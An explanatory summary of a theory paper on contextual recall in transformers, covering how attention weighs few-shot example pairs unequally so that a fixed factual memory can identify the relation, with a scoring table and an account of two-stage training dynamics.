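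Huang and colleagues build the factual memory by hand and keep it fixed. It is a feed-forward layer that returns the third element of a triplet when given the other two. One attention head before it selects the memory's input. The model first writes out the relation, then the answer. The second step is easy because attention only has to pick out the new subject, which the memory combines with the relation.

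The first step is harder because attention adds up the tokens it selects. If Alice, New York, Bob and Chicago all get equal weights, the sum doesn't show who belongs to which city, and a relation that swapped the two cities would fit equally well. The trained model solves this by giving the two pairs different weights while keeping the weights within each pair equal.

Why this works follows from how the memory scores a relation. For each subject-answer pair that the relation links, the memory adds the attention weights of the two tokens and squares the sum. The score is the total of these squares. Take a case with three subjects and three answers, where every possible way of matching them is a stored relation:

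| Attention weights (subject 1, answer 1, subject 2, answer 2) | Correct relation | Relation that swaps the two answers | Best other relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the model ignores the second example, so it cannot rule out a relation that agrees only with the first. It therefore needs to put weight on both pairs, but more on one than the other. The lead in the middle row is small, and a softmax that strongly magnifies differences turns it into near certainty.

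Training reaches this pattern in two stages. In the first, the model learns to ignore the query subject, which eliminates most of the wrong relations. The two example pairs are still interchangeable, so gradient descent gives them equal weights, and training stalls. In the second, a small random disturbance makes the weights unequal, and the larger one keeps growing. This pattern differs from that of an induction head because the model doesn't use the query subject to identify the relation.

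The number of training prompts needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of subjects. In experiments, eight prompts were often enough for high accuracy on the relation, and the second step was always perfect. Few prompts are enough because the facts are already in the memory and training only has to set the attention weights. This could help explain why a little fine-tuning can make a model much better at using facts it has already stored, although the theorem covers only the small model.

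Huang and colleagues make the task easier by training the model on the correct relation as well as on the answer. Without the relation as an intermediate target, the simplified model in the proof cannot exceed one-third accuracy. Ordinary few-shot prompts don't include the relation's name, so a language model has to represent the relation internally, perhaps as a function vector, or learn to write it out.

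*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) also studies prompts in which the model must infer the type of fact from examples. According to Huang and colleagues, the closest earlier setting gives each relation a separate set of answers. If no birthplace is ever a workplace, the model can identify the relation from a single city without working out which city belongs to whom.

The pattern of unequal pairs also appeared when Huang and colleagues trained the factual memory instead of building it, and when they used prompts with three examples. These models still had one attention head and only eight subjects. The theory predicts that in a language model, the token from which the model infers the relation attends to the examples unequally, but with similar weights on the two halves of each example. Researchers could check this prediction, but Huang and colleagues leave pretrained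 language models to future work.
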